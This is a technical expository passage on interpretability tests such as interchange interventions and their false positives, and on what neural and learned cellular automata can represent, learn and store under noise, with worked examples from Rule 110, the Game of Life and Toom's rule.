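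On this account, which translations to permit depends on the kind of system and on what one wants to predict. Linear translations have some support in the case of language models. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which they helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this use of generalisation as a test. A non-linear translation trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another set, but their translations did work on new examples of the kind they had been trained on. A convincing test therefore needs inputs that differ substantially from those used to find the translation.

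Under this reply, Searle is still partly right, because people choose the class of translations to suit their purposes. But once they have chosen it, whether any translation in that class passes all the tests is a fact about the system.

### Failures of simple mappings

Allowing only linear translations is not enough to exclude false results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Parasite Features* with a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does.

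Suppose that this neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and that another direction in the layer, which controls the verb, is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. A rotation can combine the two into their sum and their difference. (The rotation also rescales both, which makes no difference here.) For "the man" the sum is −1.5, and for "the woman" it is +0.5. An interchange intervention gives "the man" the sum from "the woman" and leaves the difference unchanged. The sum rises by 2, so each of the original values must rise by 1:

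| | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman" | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The man" with the sum from "the woman" | 0 | +0.5 | are |

The model never uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", but the intervention makes it look as if it does. The neuron carries the information about gender, the verb direction produces the effect, and only the rotation connects the two.

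*Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found such false variables in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. The translations were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. Passing the intervention tests is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an algorithm to be the right explanation.

Several algorithms can also pass without any elaborate translation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for the two cases in which only one is 1.

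Méloux and colleagues tested two such algorithms by looking for groups of neurons that could represent their inner variables. Each algorithm passed every interchange intervention with several different groups. They also worked in the other direction, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons as logic gates. Many parts computed XOR without error, and each had several consistent interpretations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the mapping isn't unique even when the system and the algorithm are both fixed.

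Whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Anyone who wants to know how the network really works needs stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that support the same answer.

### An intervention on a particle

The same kind of test could apply to the particle account of majority rules. The following proposal is an illustration and does not come from the works discussed above.

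It uses mirror-image GKL, whose boundaries move at the same speeds as those of particle rule A. It also uses the earlier example of a white region of 24 cells to the left of a black region of 30. After ten steps, the checkerboard between the two regions stretches from γ, at −10, to μ, at +10.

At this moment, replace the 12 checkerboard cells nearest to γ with white ones. This moves γ to +2, where it would have been if the original boundary had started 12 cells further right, and leaves μ where it is. It is therefore an interchange intervention on γ's position alone. The number of cells has to be even so that γ meets the checkerboard in the same alignment as before. If the particles carry out the comparison, their speeds predict the result:

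| Event | Undisturbed | After moving γ |
|---|---|---|
| γ reaches the boundary on the left | step 24 | step 36 |
| μ reaches the boundary on the right | step 30 | step 30 |
| The resulting particles meet | step 36, at +12 | step 42, at −6 |

The black region would shrink from 30 cells to 18 instead of growing to 36. If the final boundary stayed at +12, γ would be like D₁ in the direct circuit, a variable that contains information but has no effect on the result.

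The intervention also removes six 1s from the row, which might matter in itself. As a control, one could instead turn six cells white in the large black region further left, far from any boundary and at least four cells apart. GKL turns each of them black again in the next step, because its first and third neighbours to the right are both 1. This control removes the same number of 1s but moves no particle, so the new boundary should still form at +12.

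In such a simple row, the known speeds leave little doubt about the outcome. A harder test would take thousands of random rows at the condensation time, move one particle in each, and then run both the automaton and the particle model. The percentage of rows in which both produce the same final colour would be the particle model's interchange intervention accuracy. The mapping in this test is the filter that locates the particles. It is fixed in advance and has a small, finite memory, so it could not classify the rows itself.

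## What learned local rules can express and what training finds

In a neural cellular automaton, the local rule is a small neural network. Gradient descent finds this rule by repeatedly making small changes to the network's weights that reduce its error on a task. Trying rules one by one is infeasible even for simple cells. Two-state cells with the Game of Life's nine-cell neighbourhood have 2⁵¹² possible rules, according to *A New Kind of Network?* (Spitznagel and Keuper, 2026), a review of the field.

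Some researchers conclude from the Turing completeness of Rule 110 and Life that neural cellular automata are also Turing-complete. Whether they are right depends on whether the claim is about the network's design, the weights that training produced, or the tasks that training can solve.

### How a neural cellular automaton works

Each cell holds a list of numbers, called channels. Visible channels contain the input and output, such as the colour of a pixel. Hidden channels usually start at zero and store whatever the cells need to remember or pass on. At every step, a perception module combines the channels of a cell and its neighbours into a list of features, and an update network turns these features into a change in the cell's own channels. Let sᵢ(t) be the channels of cell i at step t, and Nᵢ(t) the channels of all the cells in its neighbourhood. Then

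sᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ(t) + f_φ(Nᵢ(t)).

Here f_φ is the perception module and the update network together, and φ stands for their weights. Every cell uses the same weights at every step, just as every cell of an ordinary automaton uses the same rule table. Many versions update only a random subset of cells at each step.

To train the automaton, a program runs it for T steps, compares the visible channels with the desired output, and traces the error back through all T steps to work out how to change each weight. The program usually picks T at random for each run. In this standard procedure, the error depends only on the final visible channels, so the training data don't prescribe how the automaton produces them.

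Most neural cellular automata use continuous numbers, so strictly speaking they fall outside the usual definition, which allows each cell only finitely many states. On a real computer the number of states is finite but very large. For example, a cell with ten 32-bit channels has 2³²⁰ possible states.

### Representing, learning and finding

A neural network can compute Rule 110 with weights chosen by hand. Let x, y and z be the left, centre and right cells, and let s = x + 2y + 2z:

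| Neighbourhood | 000 | 100 | 010 or 001 | 110 or 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Next state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The next state is 1 exactly when s is 2, 3 or 4. If r(u) is u with negative values replaced by 0, the next state is r(s − 1) − r(s − 2) − r(s − 4), which takes three neurons to compute. Subtracting y gives the change the update equation requires.

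So a neural cellular automaton can represent a Turing-complete rule, and no experiment is needed to establish it. Two other claims are easy to confuse with this one:

- Training has produced a Turing-complete rule. This is a claim about one particular set of weights, and a network with the same design could equally have learned to turn every cell into 0.
- Training can find a starting configuration, or program, that makes an automaton do a given task. Universality guarantees that suitable configurations exist, but Cook had to design the ones for Rule 110.

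*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) applies neural cellular automata to recognising the strings of a formal language. It calls the question of their expressive power "trivial" on the grounds that cellular automata are Turing-complete. This is fair for the class as a whole, but the class also includes automata that only shift their rows. Knowing that some members are Turing-complete doesn't tell us what rule a particular training run has found.

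### A network that learned Rule 110

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) goes further and infers universality from an experiment. Its architecture, SEAD, is a neural cellular automaton whose cells return to a discrete state after every step. The network scores each possible state, and the cell takes the one with the highest score.

For Rule 110, Wei trained SEAD on random rows of 32 cells, giving it the correct next row each time. The trained network then predicted the next state of every cell correctly in test rows of 32 to 1,000 cells. Wei concludes that this "empirically indicates that the SEAD architecture itself possesses Turing completeness". Spelled out, the argument is:

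1. Rule 110 is Turing-complete, as Cook proved.
2. The trained network gives the same next state as Rule 110 for every neighbourhood.
3. Because cells return to exact states after each step, the network and Rule 110 produce the same rows for any number of steps.
4. The trained network can therefore run any program that Rule 110 can, so the architecture can represent a Turing-complete rule.

The evidence for the second step is unusually good because the test covers every case. Rule 110 has only eight neighbourhoods, and a random row of 1,000 cells contains each of them about 125 times. Success on longer rows adds little evidence, because a row of 1,000 cells contains the same eight neighbourhoods as a row of 32.

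The conclusion follows, provided that the row is infinite and someone supplies Cook's encoder and a decoder. But we already know from the three neurons above that such a network can represent Rule 110. The experiment adds evidence that gradient descent can find a universal rule when the training data contain the correct answer for every entry in its table. The procedure doesn't depend on the rule being universal. It would apply equally to Rule 76, which also has a table of eight entries but whose rows stop changing after one step. Wei acknowledges that discovering an unknown rule from data would be harder, and leaves it for future work. The experiment also didn't involve finding a program, since all the rows were random.

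### Why this leaves addition unexplained

Wei also trained SEAD to add binary numbers. With 99 weights and training on 16-digit numbers, it added numbers of up to a million digits without a mistake:

| Digits | Steps, random numbers | Steps, 11…1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,025 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | 1,000,001 |

In the binary sum 11…1 + 1, the carry has to pass through every column. When two random binary numbers are added, a column passes a carry on only if exactly one of its two digits is 1. This happens half the time, so long chains of carries are rare.

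The Turing completeness of the Rule 110 network does not show how the adding network adds, because the adding network has different weights and follows a different local rule. Wei did not show that this rule is universal, and even a proof that it was would not reveal the method the network uses. One could compile an addition program into a starting row for Rule 110, and Cook's gliders would then produce the same sums by running a cyclic tag system. The SEAD architecture can represent both that method and the one in which a carry moves along the digits.

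When SEAD adds, information moves only one cell per step, so a carry that crosses a million columns needs about a million steps, whatever else the network does. The step counts match this. Wei trained the network on the single steps of a known local rule, not on finished sums, so the training data already contained the method. By contrast, *NCPU* (2026) describes automata that learned to add numbers of up to eight bits from starting and target grids, and reports that a travelling carry emerged during training.

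### Finite rows and accumulating errors

A row of 1,000 cells is too short for even the smallest published example of Cook's construction, and no run on a finite row can demonstrate Turing completeness.

A laptop also has finite memory, but people call it universal because the same design would work with any amount. A learned local rule is similar, since its weights don't depend on the length of the row. In theory, a continuous cell could also store a whole tape in a single number with unlimited digits. But real hardware has fixed precision, so adding more memory requires adding more cells.

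Errors are a more serious difficulty. A network that gets 99.999% of cells right will make about ten mistakes in a run of 1,000 cells for 1,000 steps, and one wrong cell can change the result of a glider collision. SEAD avoids this problem by choosing an exact state at every step, so a small numerical error disappears as long as it doesn't change which state has the highest score. Rule 110 has only eight cases and the network gets them all right, so no errors accumulate. In automata with continuous states, small errors can accumulate.

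### Training a continuous automaton towards universality

In *A Path to Universal Neural Cellular Automata* (2025), Béna, Goodman and colleagues aim to train a universal cellular automaton with continuous states by gradient descent. They present their results as first steps, not as proof that they have produced one.

They divide each cell's channels into a mutable state, which holds the data, and an immutable state, which they call hardware. The hardware can differ from cell to cell but stays fixed during a run. The update network calculates several possible changes V₁, …, V_N from the cell's neighbourhood, and the cell's state changes by the weighted sum

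ΔS = α₁V₁ + … + α_N V_N.

The hardware determines the weights α, so the same network can behave differently in an input region and an output region. Gradient descent trains both the network, which all tasks share, and the hardware.

The automaton learned to copy a matrix to another part of the grid, multiply two matrices, and transpose or rotate one. At first Béna and colleagues trained a separate hardware pattern for each task, and each pattern covered the whole grid. These patterns did not transfer. For example, one that moved a matrix from the bottom left to the top right could not do the reverse. They then trained three reusable components, which mark the input cells, mark the output cells and identify the task. A person arranges these for each new problem, so the matrices can vary in size and position. Training new hardware with the update network frozen was about twice as fast as retraining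 the whole model.

Béna and colleagues tested their automaton by using it to run a classifier for handwritten digits. The classifier multiplies an image's 784 pixel values by a matrix of weights and picks the digit with the highest score. The automaton had learned to multiply 8×8 matrices, so they split the calculation into blocks of that size, ran the blocks in parallel, and added up the results outside the automaton, using 98 blocks for each digit's score. The original classifier was right 84% of the time and the automaton's version about 60%, and the two agreed on about 69% of images. Béna and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to errors that build up over the many small multiplications.

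They also chained operations, for example by copying a matrix into two corners, multiplying the copies and rotating the product. Someone outside the automaton replaced the hardware between these stages. In a universal machine, the next operation must depend on the machine's own data, and the machine must be able to continue this way indefinitely. Multiplying matrices on a fixed schedule requires neither, so the experiments are better evidence that training can produce several reusable operations in one continuous automaton, with some loss of accuracy.

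### Searching for a starting configuration

Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Models*, treat the starting configuration as something to be learned. Their model calculates

Φ(x) = D(Fᵀ(p ⊕ E(x))).

E and D are the encoder and decoder, F is the automaton's global rule, and T is the first step that meets a halting condition. The pattern p is the program, and ⊕ places it on the grid with the encoded input. The search changes p and, in some experiments, the local rule as well.

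Bocchese and colleagues prove that for some automata, with the rule, encoder, decoder and halting condition fixed, every computable function has a finite program p. The proof takes a universal Turing machine that keeps the description of the simulated machine separate from its data, and uses that description as p. Rendell's machine gives the same result for the Game of Life. A search through all finite patterns would therefore eventually reach a correct program for any computable function. The theorem sets no limit on how long the search would take, and testing a pattern on a finite number of inputs can't confirm that it is correct for every input.

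None of the automata in the experiments comes with a proof of this kind. The main one, EM43, has four states per cell and a three-cell neighbourhood. An input x is a marked cell x places to the right of an origin, and the output is the position of the rightmost marked cell when the automaton halts. A genetic algorithm with 40,000 candidates per generation searched for the program and 60 of the 64 entries in the rule table, using inputs from 0 to 30:

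| Function | Generations | Correct, training inputs | Correct, inputs up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 2x | 90 | 100% | 100% |
| remainder of x divided by 4 | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| x/3, rounded | 400 | 100% | 100% |
| x if even, 2x if odd | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| a × b | 800 | under 20% | under 10% |

The five successful solutions each contain only 140 bits, yet they work on inputs far beyond those used to find them. The attempt at multiplication, which takes two inputs, used a longer program and still failed. Bocchese and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was too little searching, an unsuitable encoding or the automaton itself.

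In the Game of Life experiments, the rule was fixed and the search varied only the placement of gliders. The input was the position of a block, and the output was the position of the leftmost block once the pattern had stopped changing. A search of 40,000 random placements of two gliders found programs for x − 2, x − 1, x + 1, x + 2 and x + 5, all correct on every test input up to 200. These tasks resemble Conway's sliding-block memory, where gliders also shift a block by a fixed distance.

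The next task was to add 1 to even numbers and subtract 1 from odd ones. After a million placements of three gliders, the best program was right for 60% of the training inputs and 50% of the test inputs. Life can compute this function, but Bocchese and colleagues point out that its universality does not necessarily hold with their simple encoder, decoder and halting condition. The search was also difficult. Moving a glider slightly could change the result completely, so a fairly good program gave little indication of where to find a better one, and random guessing did almost as well as a genetic algorithm.

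### The Game of Life as a learning problem

Learning a local rule from examples can fail too, even when a small network could represent it. The Game of Life is a good example. If C is the state of a cell and N the number of its live neighbours, the cell is alive at the next step exactly when 2N + C is 5, 6 or 7. With v = 2N + C, four neurons are enough:

r(v − 4) − r(v − 5) − r(v − 7) + r(v − 8).

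In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020), Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon trained small networks to predict a Life pattern one or more steps ahead without seeing the steps in between. The smallest networks that could represent the answer rarely learned it, and reliable training required many more weights. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reported the same difficulty with a minimal network, which never learned to predict three or more steps ahead. Genetic algorithms had similar difficulty.

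The Game of Life is hard to learn partly because the correct output rises and then falls as the number of live neighbours increases, so the outputs of several neurons have to cancel exactly. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) finds that a single step becomes easier to learn if the neurons use polynomials instead of the usual simple functions. The chance that training finds the right rule can change even if the set of rules the network can express stays the same.

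### Working out a rule by watching it

*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) tests whether networks can infer a rule they were not trained on. The automata have two states and run on an eight-by-eight grid with opposite edges joined. A cell's next state depends on its own state and on how many of its eight neighbours are in state 1, so a rule is a table with 18 rows, and there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules. Guo and Liu trained networks on half of these rules and tested them on the other half. From eight successive configurations, the network has to predict the next eight, and a prediction counts as correct only if all 512 cells are right. The test left out cases that depend on a table row the input did not show.

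Three kinds of network took part. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the grid. A transformer, the design behind most language models, lets each position draw on information from other positions. A diffusion model starts with random values and gradually removes the noise. The table gives the share of fully correct predictions, averaged over three training runs:

| Network | Weights | Trained on Life only | Unfamiliar rules |
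|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 116,097 | 100% | 18.9% |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 165,825 | 100% | 25.8% |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 924,801 | 100% | 85.6% |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 6,581,505 | 100% | 52.7% |
| Diffusion | 85,697 | 24.9% | 0% |

The convolutional network predicted 96.3% of individual cells correctly on unfamiliar rules. This is much higher than 18.9%, but errors add up over 512 cells. Even at 99.9% accuracy per cell, about two in five predictions would contain a mistake.

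The convolutional network did not fail for lack of capacity. All the observations it needed were within its reach, and a related network with some filters set by hand got every prediction right. Training the original five times longer raised its score only to about 21%. Even the largest transformer failed in one of its three runs, never doing better than a model that ignores the observations.

Guo and Liu traced the failures to three causes and found a small change that corrected each:

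- A transformer reads the grid as one long sequence, which separates cells that are next to each other. With a common one-dimensional way of encoding positions, a two-layer transformer got only 39.1% of Life predictions right, and 95% of its errors were in cells along the border. Encoding the row and column separately gave 100%, with the same number of weights.
- To learn from an observation, a network must connect a neighbourhood with the state that followed it one step later. Giving each position its neighbourhood from the previous configuration raised the two-layer transformer's score on unfamiliar rules from 25.8% to 99.9%, with only 704 additional weights.
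- A diffusion model normally revises all eight predicted configurations together, so the later ones depend on earlier ones that are still changing. Finishing each configuration before starting the next raised the score of one model on Life from 42.2% to 99.9%.

The diffusion model had the same weights in both tests. They already contained what was needed to predict Life, but the usual way of running the model did not use it. Another design, which directly pairs each observation with its outcome, got every unfamiliar rule right with 2,625 weights. Guo and Liu conclude that structure improves a model's reliability rather than its capability.

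### Recovering a hidden table entry

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tests whether a transformer can fill in part of a rule table that the training data never show directly. The main example is Rule 150, in which a cell becomes 1 if its three-cell neighbourhood contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose the entry for 110 is hidden. The correct output is 0, but the three neighbourhoods that differ from 110 in one cell (010, 100 and 111) all give 1. Guessing from the most similar examples therefore gives the wrong answer, and Gray proves that several standard statistical methods fail for this reason.

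The hidden entry still affects the training loss indirectly. Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict four successive rows of 101 cells, and left out of the loss any errors at cells where the hidden neighbourhood occurred. A wrong state at one of those cells leads to wrong predictions in the next row, which the loss does include. Gray confirmed that two steps contain enough information to determine the missing output.

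How much of this information reached the network depended on the training method. Gray compared three methods on Rule D, which has a five-cell neighbourhood, with eight of its 32 entries hidden:

| What the network passes from one step to the next | Accuracy on hidden entries | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| States rounded to 0 or 1 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Nothing (one step only) | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

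Always guessing the most common output would score 62.5%. Rounding keeps SEAD's long runs exact, but here it made learning harder because it removes the small changes in probability that gradient descent uses to find which way to adjust the weights.

Rule 150 was harder to learn from only seven visible entries. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the hidden entry. Gray then trained for 220 passes on the neighbourhoods that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Gray also proves that a single transformer layer can represent any two-state rule with a three-cell neighbourhood, so the 72 shorter runs that failed did so even though their network could represent Rule 150.

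Rule 150 can be hard to learn even with no entries hidden. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) compares three elementary rules using the same starting rows and training settings, and finds Rule 110 easy to learn, Rule 90 intermediate and Rule 150 hard. This order is almost the reverse of how hard they are to predict once the rule is known. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, while Rules 90 and 150 have a shortcut that just adds up starting cells.

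## How trained cellular automata carry out their tasks

A trained local rule is often small enough to examine completely, but every cell uses the same rule at every step, so no part of it is specific to one place or time. In most neural networks, each neuron has a fixed position and its own weights, so researchers can look for a variable in a fixed group of neurons. In a cellular automaton, a moving pattern such as a glider occupies different cells at every step, and the rule-table entries that move it also apply everywhere else. The internal organisation of a trained automaton therefore lies in patterns spread over space and time. To test whether a pattern matters, researchers can change the configuration in one place or change the rule everywhere.

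In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) trained automata to store a single bit while noise keeps changing the cells. The successful rules do this in several ways.

### Storing one bit on a noisy grid

The automata have two states and a square grid with opposite edges joined. All cells start in the same state, which is the stored bit, and the bit is later read from the majority state. At every step, a cell follows the rule with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, noise sets it to 1 with probability (1 + η)/2 and to 0 the rest of the time, where the bias η lies between −1 and 1. If p is 10% and η is 0.5, for example, noise sets 7.5% of the cells to 1 and 2.5% to 0 at every step. A rule is a robust memory if, over some range of noise strengths and biases, the bit's survival time grows without limit as the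 grid gets larger.

A rule can easily correct scattered errors, but large islands of wrong cells are more dangerous, and noise will eventually produce one somewhere on a large grid. If the noise is biased towards the island's state, the island's edges advance at a steady speed, so the rule must erase islands in time proportional to their width. Ordinary voting is too slow. A vote among a cell and its four nearest neighbours leaves square islands in place, as it did in density classification. Unbiased noise wears them away, but in simulations that Gács (2023) describes in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, a square of width n lasts for about n² steps.

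### Toom's rule

The vote that Bušić and colleagues used on an infinite grid, among a cell, the one above and the one to the right, solves this problem too. It is known as Toom's rule. Other researchers introduced it in 1969, and the mathematician Andrei Toom proved in 1974 that it withstands noise. Here it erases a square of nine 1s surrounded by 0s:

| Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
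|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 110 | 100 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 111 | 111 | 110 | 100 | 000 | 000 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 | 110 | 100 | 000 |

The top right corner disappears first because the cells above it and to its right are both 0. This exposes the next diagonal, which disappears next, and so on.

This works for an island of any shape. The island fits inside a right-angled triangle with a vertical side on the left, a horizontal side at the bottom and the sloping side facing the top right. A cell to the left of the triangle stays 0 because the cell above it is also outside, and a cell below the triangle stays 0 because the cell to its right is also outside. Every cell on the sloping side has both of these neighbours outside the triangle, so it becomes 0. The triangle loses one diagonal per step until nothing is left. Islands of 0s disappear in the same way, since the majority rule is the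 same for both states.

Toom proved a general theorem to show that the rule also works while noise keeps adding errors. A rule is monotone if changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. If a monotone rule erases every finite island of either state when there is no noise, it is a robust memory under weak enough noise when all cells update at once. The proofs guarantee very little noise tolerance. *Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours* (2022) proves that the noise threshold for Toom's rule is above 2.8 in a million, while Pajouheshgar and colleagues cite a threshold of about 14%.

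Toom's rule can also protect a computation. In *A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021), each cell of a one-dimensional automaton becomes a plane of identical copies. Each step first applies Toom's rule within the planes, then the one-dimensional rule along the lines that connect them. In principle, this would let Rule 110 run on unreliable cells.

### Which votes can store a bit

Pajouheshgar and colleagues proved that Toom's three cells are one of many choices of voters that give a robust memory. Their theorem covers votes among any odd number of cells in the three-by-three block around a cell, with all cells updating at once. Such a vote gives a robust memory unless rotating the set of voters by 180 degrees about some cell leaves the set unchanged.

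Symmetry causes failure because it stops straight boundaries from moving. Suppose the voters are symmetric about the cell itself, and a boundary with 0s on its left and 1s on its right moves right. Rotating the picture by half a turn puts the 1s on the left and makes the boundary move left. Exchanging 0s and 1s in the original picture also puts the 1s on the left, but the boundary still moves right. The same boundary can't move both ways, so it must stand still. A large island with gently curved edges then never shrinks, and biased noise makes it grow.

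If the voters have no such symmetry, some sloping boundaries must move. The proof encloses an island in two diamonds, one wide and one tall, with edges along such boundaries. Because the rule is monotone, the island stays inside both diamonds, which travel at different velocities. Once the diamonds no longer overlap, the island is gone. Toom's theorem then extends the result to weak noise.

One of these rules, called A, takes a vote among the four nearest neighbours and the cell diagonally up and to the right. It turns an island into a pentagon that keeps shrinking. The theorem doesn't extend to larger neighbourhoods. Pajouheshgar and colleagues give a counterexample, an asymmetric vote among cells up to two places away that fails to erase large squares.

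### Memories that training found

Random rules for a three-by-three neighbourhood are almost never robust memories, so Pajouheshgar and colleagues trained neural cellular automata, each with 128 neurons and a single channel, to find rules that are. Each training grid started in one state, apart from large patches of the other. They added up to 5% noise, ran the automaton for one to eight steps, and penalised every difference from the original state. After training, they gave the network each of the 512 possible neighbourhoods and recorded whether the output was closer to 0 or to 1. This produced an ordinary rule table, and they used the network only to find it.

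Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced robust memories. None of them is a majority vote, and none treats 0 and 1 alike. Most of the unsuccessful runs ended with a rule that resembles a symmetric vote. Training used only synchronous updates, but in simulations all 37 rules also worked when cells updated at random moments. The table compares rule A with three of the learned rules, called B, C and D, under random updating:

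| Rule | How islands disappear | Highest tolerable p, unbiased noise | Noise always 1 | Noise always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | shrink as pentagons | 26% | 4% | 4% |
| B | shrink into small moving triangles | 22% | 4% | 3% |
| C | squeezed along a slanted axis | 26% | 8% | 10% |
| D | need help from noise | no memory | memory only at intermediate p | no figure |

These thresholds come from simulations. Below the threshold, the chance of losing the bit falls exponentially with the width of the grid. For rule A with unbiased noise at half the threshold, the fitted formula implies that widening the grid by ten cells makes losing the bit about 8,000 times less likely.

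Without noise, Rule D leaves small islands of 0s in a background of 1s unchanged, so it can't be a memory in Toom's sense. Under unbiased noise, the islands join up and 0s take over. But moderate noise that favours 1s destabilises the islands, and the automaton then keeps its stored bit. Rule D is not monotone, so Toom's theorem doesn't apply.

B and C are monotone, so the theorem could apply to them if someone proved that they erase every finite island. Pajouheshgar and colleagues instead placed large islands on the grid and watched them disappear. This intervention on the configuration shows that the rules correct such errors. The words "squeezed" and "triangles" describe the pictures, and Pajouheshgar and colleagues don't calculate the thresholds from them.

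Mean-field theory, a standard method of prediction, tracks only the proportion of 1s and treats neighbouring cells as independent. It correctly predicts that rule A has a memory, but it overestimates the noise level up to which the rule works, putting it at 47%. For rules B and C, it wrongly predicts no memory at any noise level. These two rules must therefore depend on how the 1s are arranged, which an average over the rule table leaves out.

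For A, B and C, it took about 50 or more random changes to the 512 entries in the rule table before half of the altered rules could no longer erase islands of both kinds. But one well-chosen change is enough to destroy the memory. If the altered rule turns a 0 surrounded by 0s into a 1, a grid of 0s becomes a grid of 1s in a single synchronous step. With random updating, neighbouring cells usually correct these errors one by one, and the memory survives weak noise. Whether an automaton is a memory therefore depends on the timing of the updates as well as the rule table.

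### Squeezing an island

Learned rules are sometimes hard to interpret and to analyse mathematically, according to Lake and Ro (2025), in *Squeezing codes*. They designed simple rules by hand that also remove islands by squeezing. In one of them, 0s spread to the cells above and below at even steps, and 1s spread to the left and right at odd steps. An island of 0s then grows taller and narrower. This is what happens to one that starts six cells wide and four tall:

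| Step | Width | Height | Wrong cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 0 | none | 0 |

The number of wrong cells rises three times before reaching zero, whereas Toom's triangle only shrinks. Islands of 1s grow wider and flatter until they disappear. Lake and Ro used Toom's theorem to prove that the rule is a robust memory under synchronous updates, and used simulations for random updates.

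The two mechanisms also behave differently in situations unrelated to storing a bit. From a random starting grid, Toom's rule sometimes gets stuck with a strip of the minority state running all the way across, while the squeezing rule always reached a uniform state quickly in simulations.

Mean-field theory fails for squeezing rules too, but Lake and Ro improved it by tracking small groups of neighbouring cells. The new version matched the simulated thresholds well. It also predicted that a slightly altered rule, in which a cell's next state no longer depends on its current one, would work in any number of dimensions, and simulations were consistent with this. That agreement is stronger evidence for the mechanism than a picture of an island shrinking.

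### Rules made of logic gates

Another approach is to train a rule that people can read directly. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the neurons with logic gates. Each gate has two inputs with fixed connections, and training determines which of the 16 possible operations it performs. Gradient descent needs gradual changes, so during training the gates work on numbers between 0 and 1. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. After training, each gate keeps only its most probable operation, so the local rule becomes an exact logic circuit.

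Miotti and colleagues first trained such a circuit on all 512 neighbourhoods of the Game of Life, and it learned the rule perfectly. Of its 3,199 gates, 336 do more than pass on one of their inputs. Anyone can trace what these gates do, but the circuit is much harder to understand than the instruction to count live neighbours.

The next task was to turn a random 16-by-16 grid of cells into a checkerboard of two-by-two squares. Each cell had eight bits of memory, and the program measured the error only after 20 steps. The trained circuit had 22 active gates, and removing those with no connection to the output left five.

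With five gates, one can work out any cell's next state by hand. But the automaton also did several things that Miotti and colleagues had not planned:

- The checkerboard spread from the bottom left to the top right, although the design favours no direction.
- The circuit also worked on a grid four times larger when it ran for four times as many steps.
- When Miotti and colleagues switched off a large block of cells, the rest of the pattern survived. When they switched the block back on, it repaired itself.

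The five gates and the starting grid fully determine all of this, but the circuit diagram doesn't show a moving front or how distant cells settle on consistent positions for the squares. An explanation would have to describe the finished and unfinished regions and the boundary between them, and predict what happens if someone moves the boundary. The damage tests are interventions, but they only show that the pattern recovers and don't explain how. Rule 110 is a more extreme case, since its table has only eight entries and Cook still needed years to work out how its gliders could compute.

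In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) contrast neural networks with the Game of Life, where they think both the program and the machine can be read from the grid. This is true of computers that people have built from known guns and eaters. Training a cellular automaton produces no list of parts, so someone has to work out which patterns are the parts.

### Hidden channels in a digit classifier

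When cells store continuous numbers, researchers often begin by looking at pictures of the hidden channels. *MetaLearnNCA* (2026) shows such pictures for handwritten digits. Some channels look chaotic, while others seem to respond to spots or particular shapes, though the only evidence for this is how the pictures look.

*Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels* (Guichard and Nichele, 2026) combines pictures with measurements and an intervention. Its automaton has about 9,800 weights and 16 channels per cell. One channel contains the image, ten hold the cell's vote for each digit, and five are hidden. In the pictures, one hidden channel seems to mark edges and another seems to mark where strokes cross, even when the digit is half the usual size.

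Two measurements support a division of labour among the channels. The hidden channels soon vary strongly from place to place, while the voting channels stay almost uniform because all the cells agree. The average similarity between pairs of hidden channels is close to zero, from which Guichard and Nichele conclude that each channel has its own specialised role. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because two unrelated random patterns would usually also have a similarity near zero, and positive and negative values can cancel in an average. Both measurements are correlational, and neither shows what the automaton would do without a particular channel.

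For the intervention, Guichard and Nichele copied the hidden channels of a fully trained automaton, the teacher, into a new one, the student, at the start of each run. They did this in three ways:

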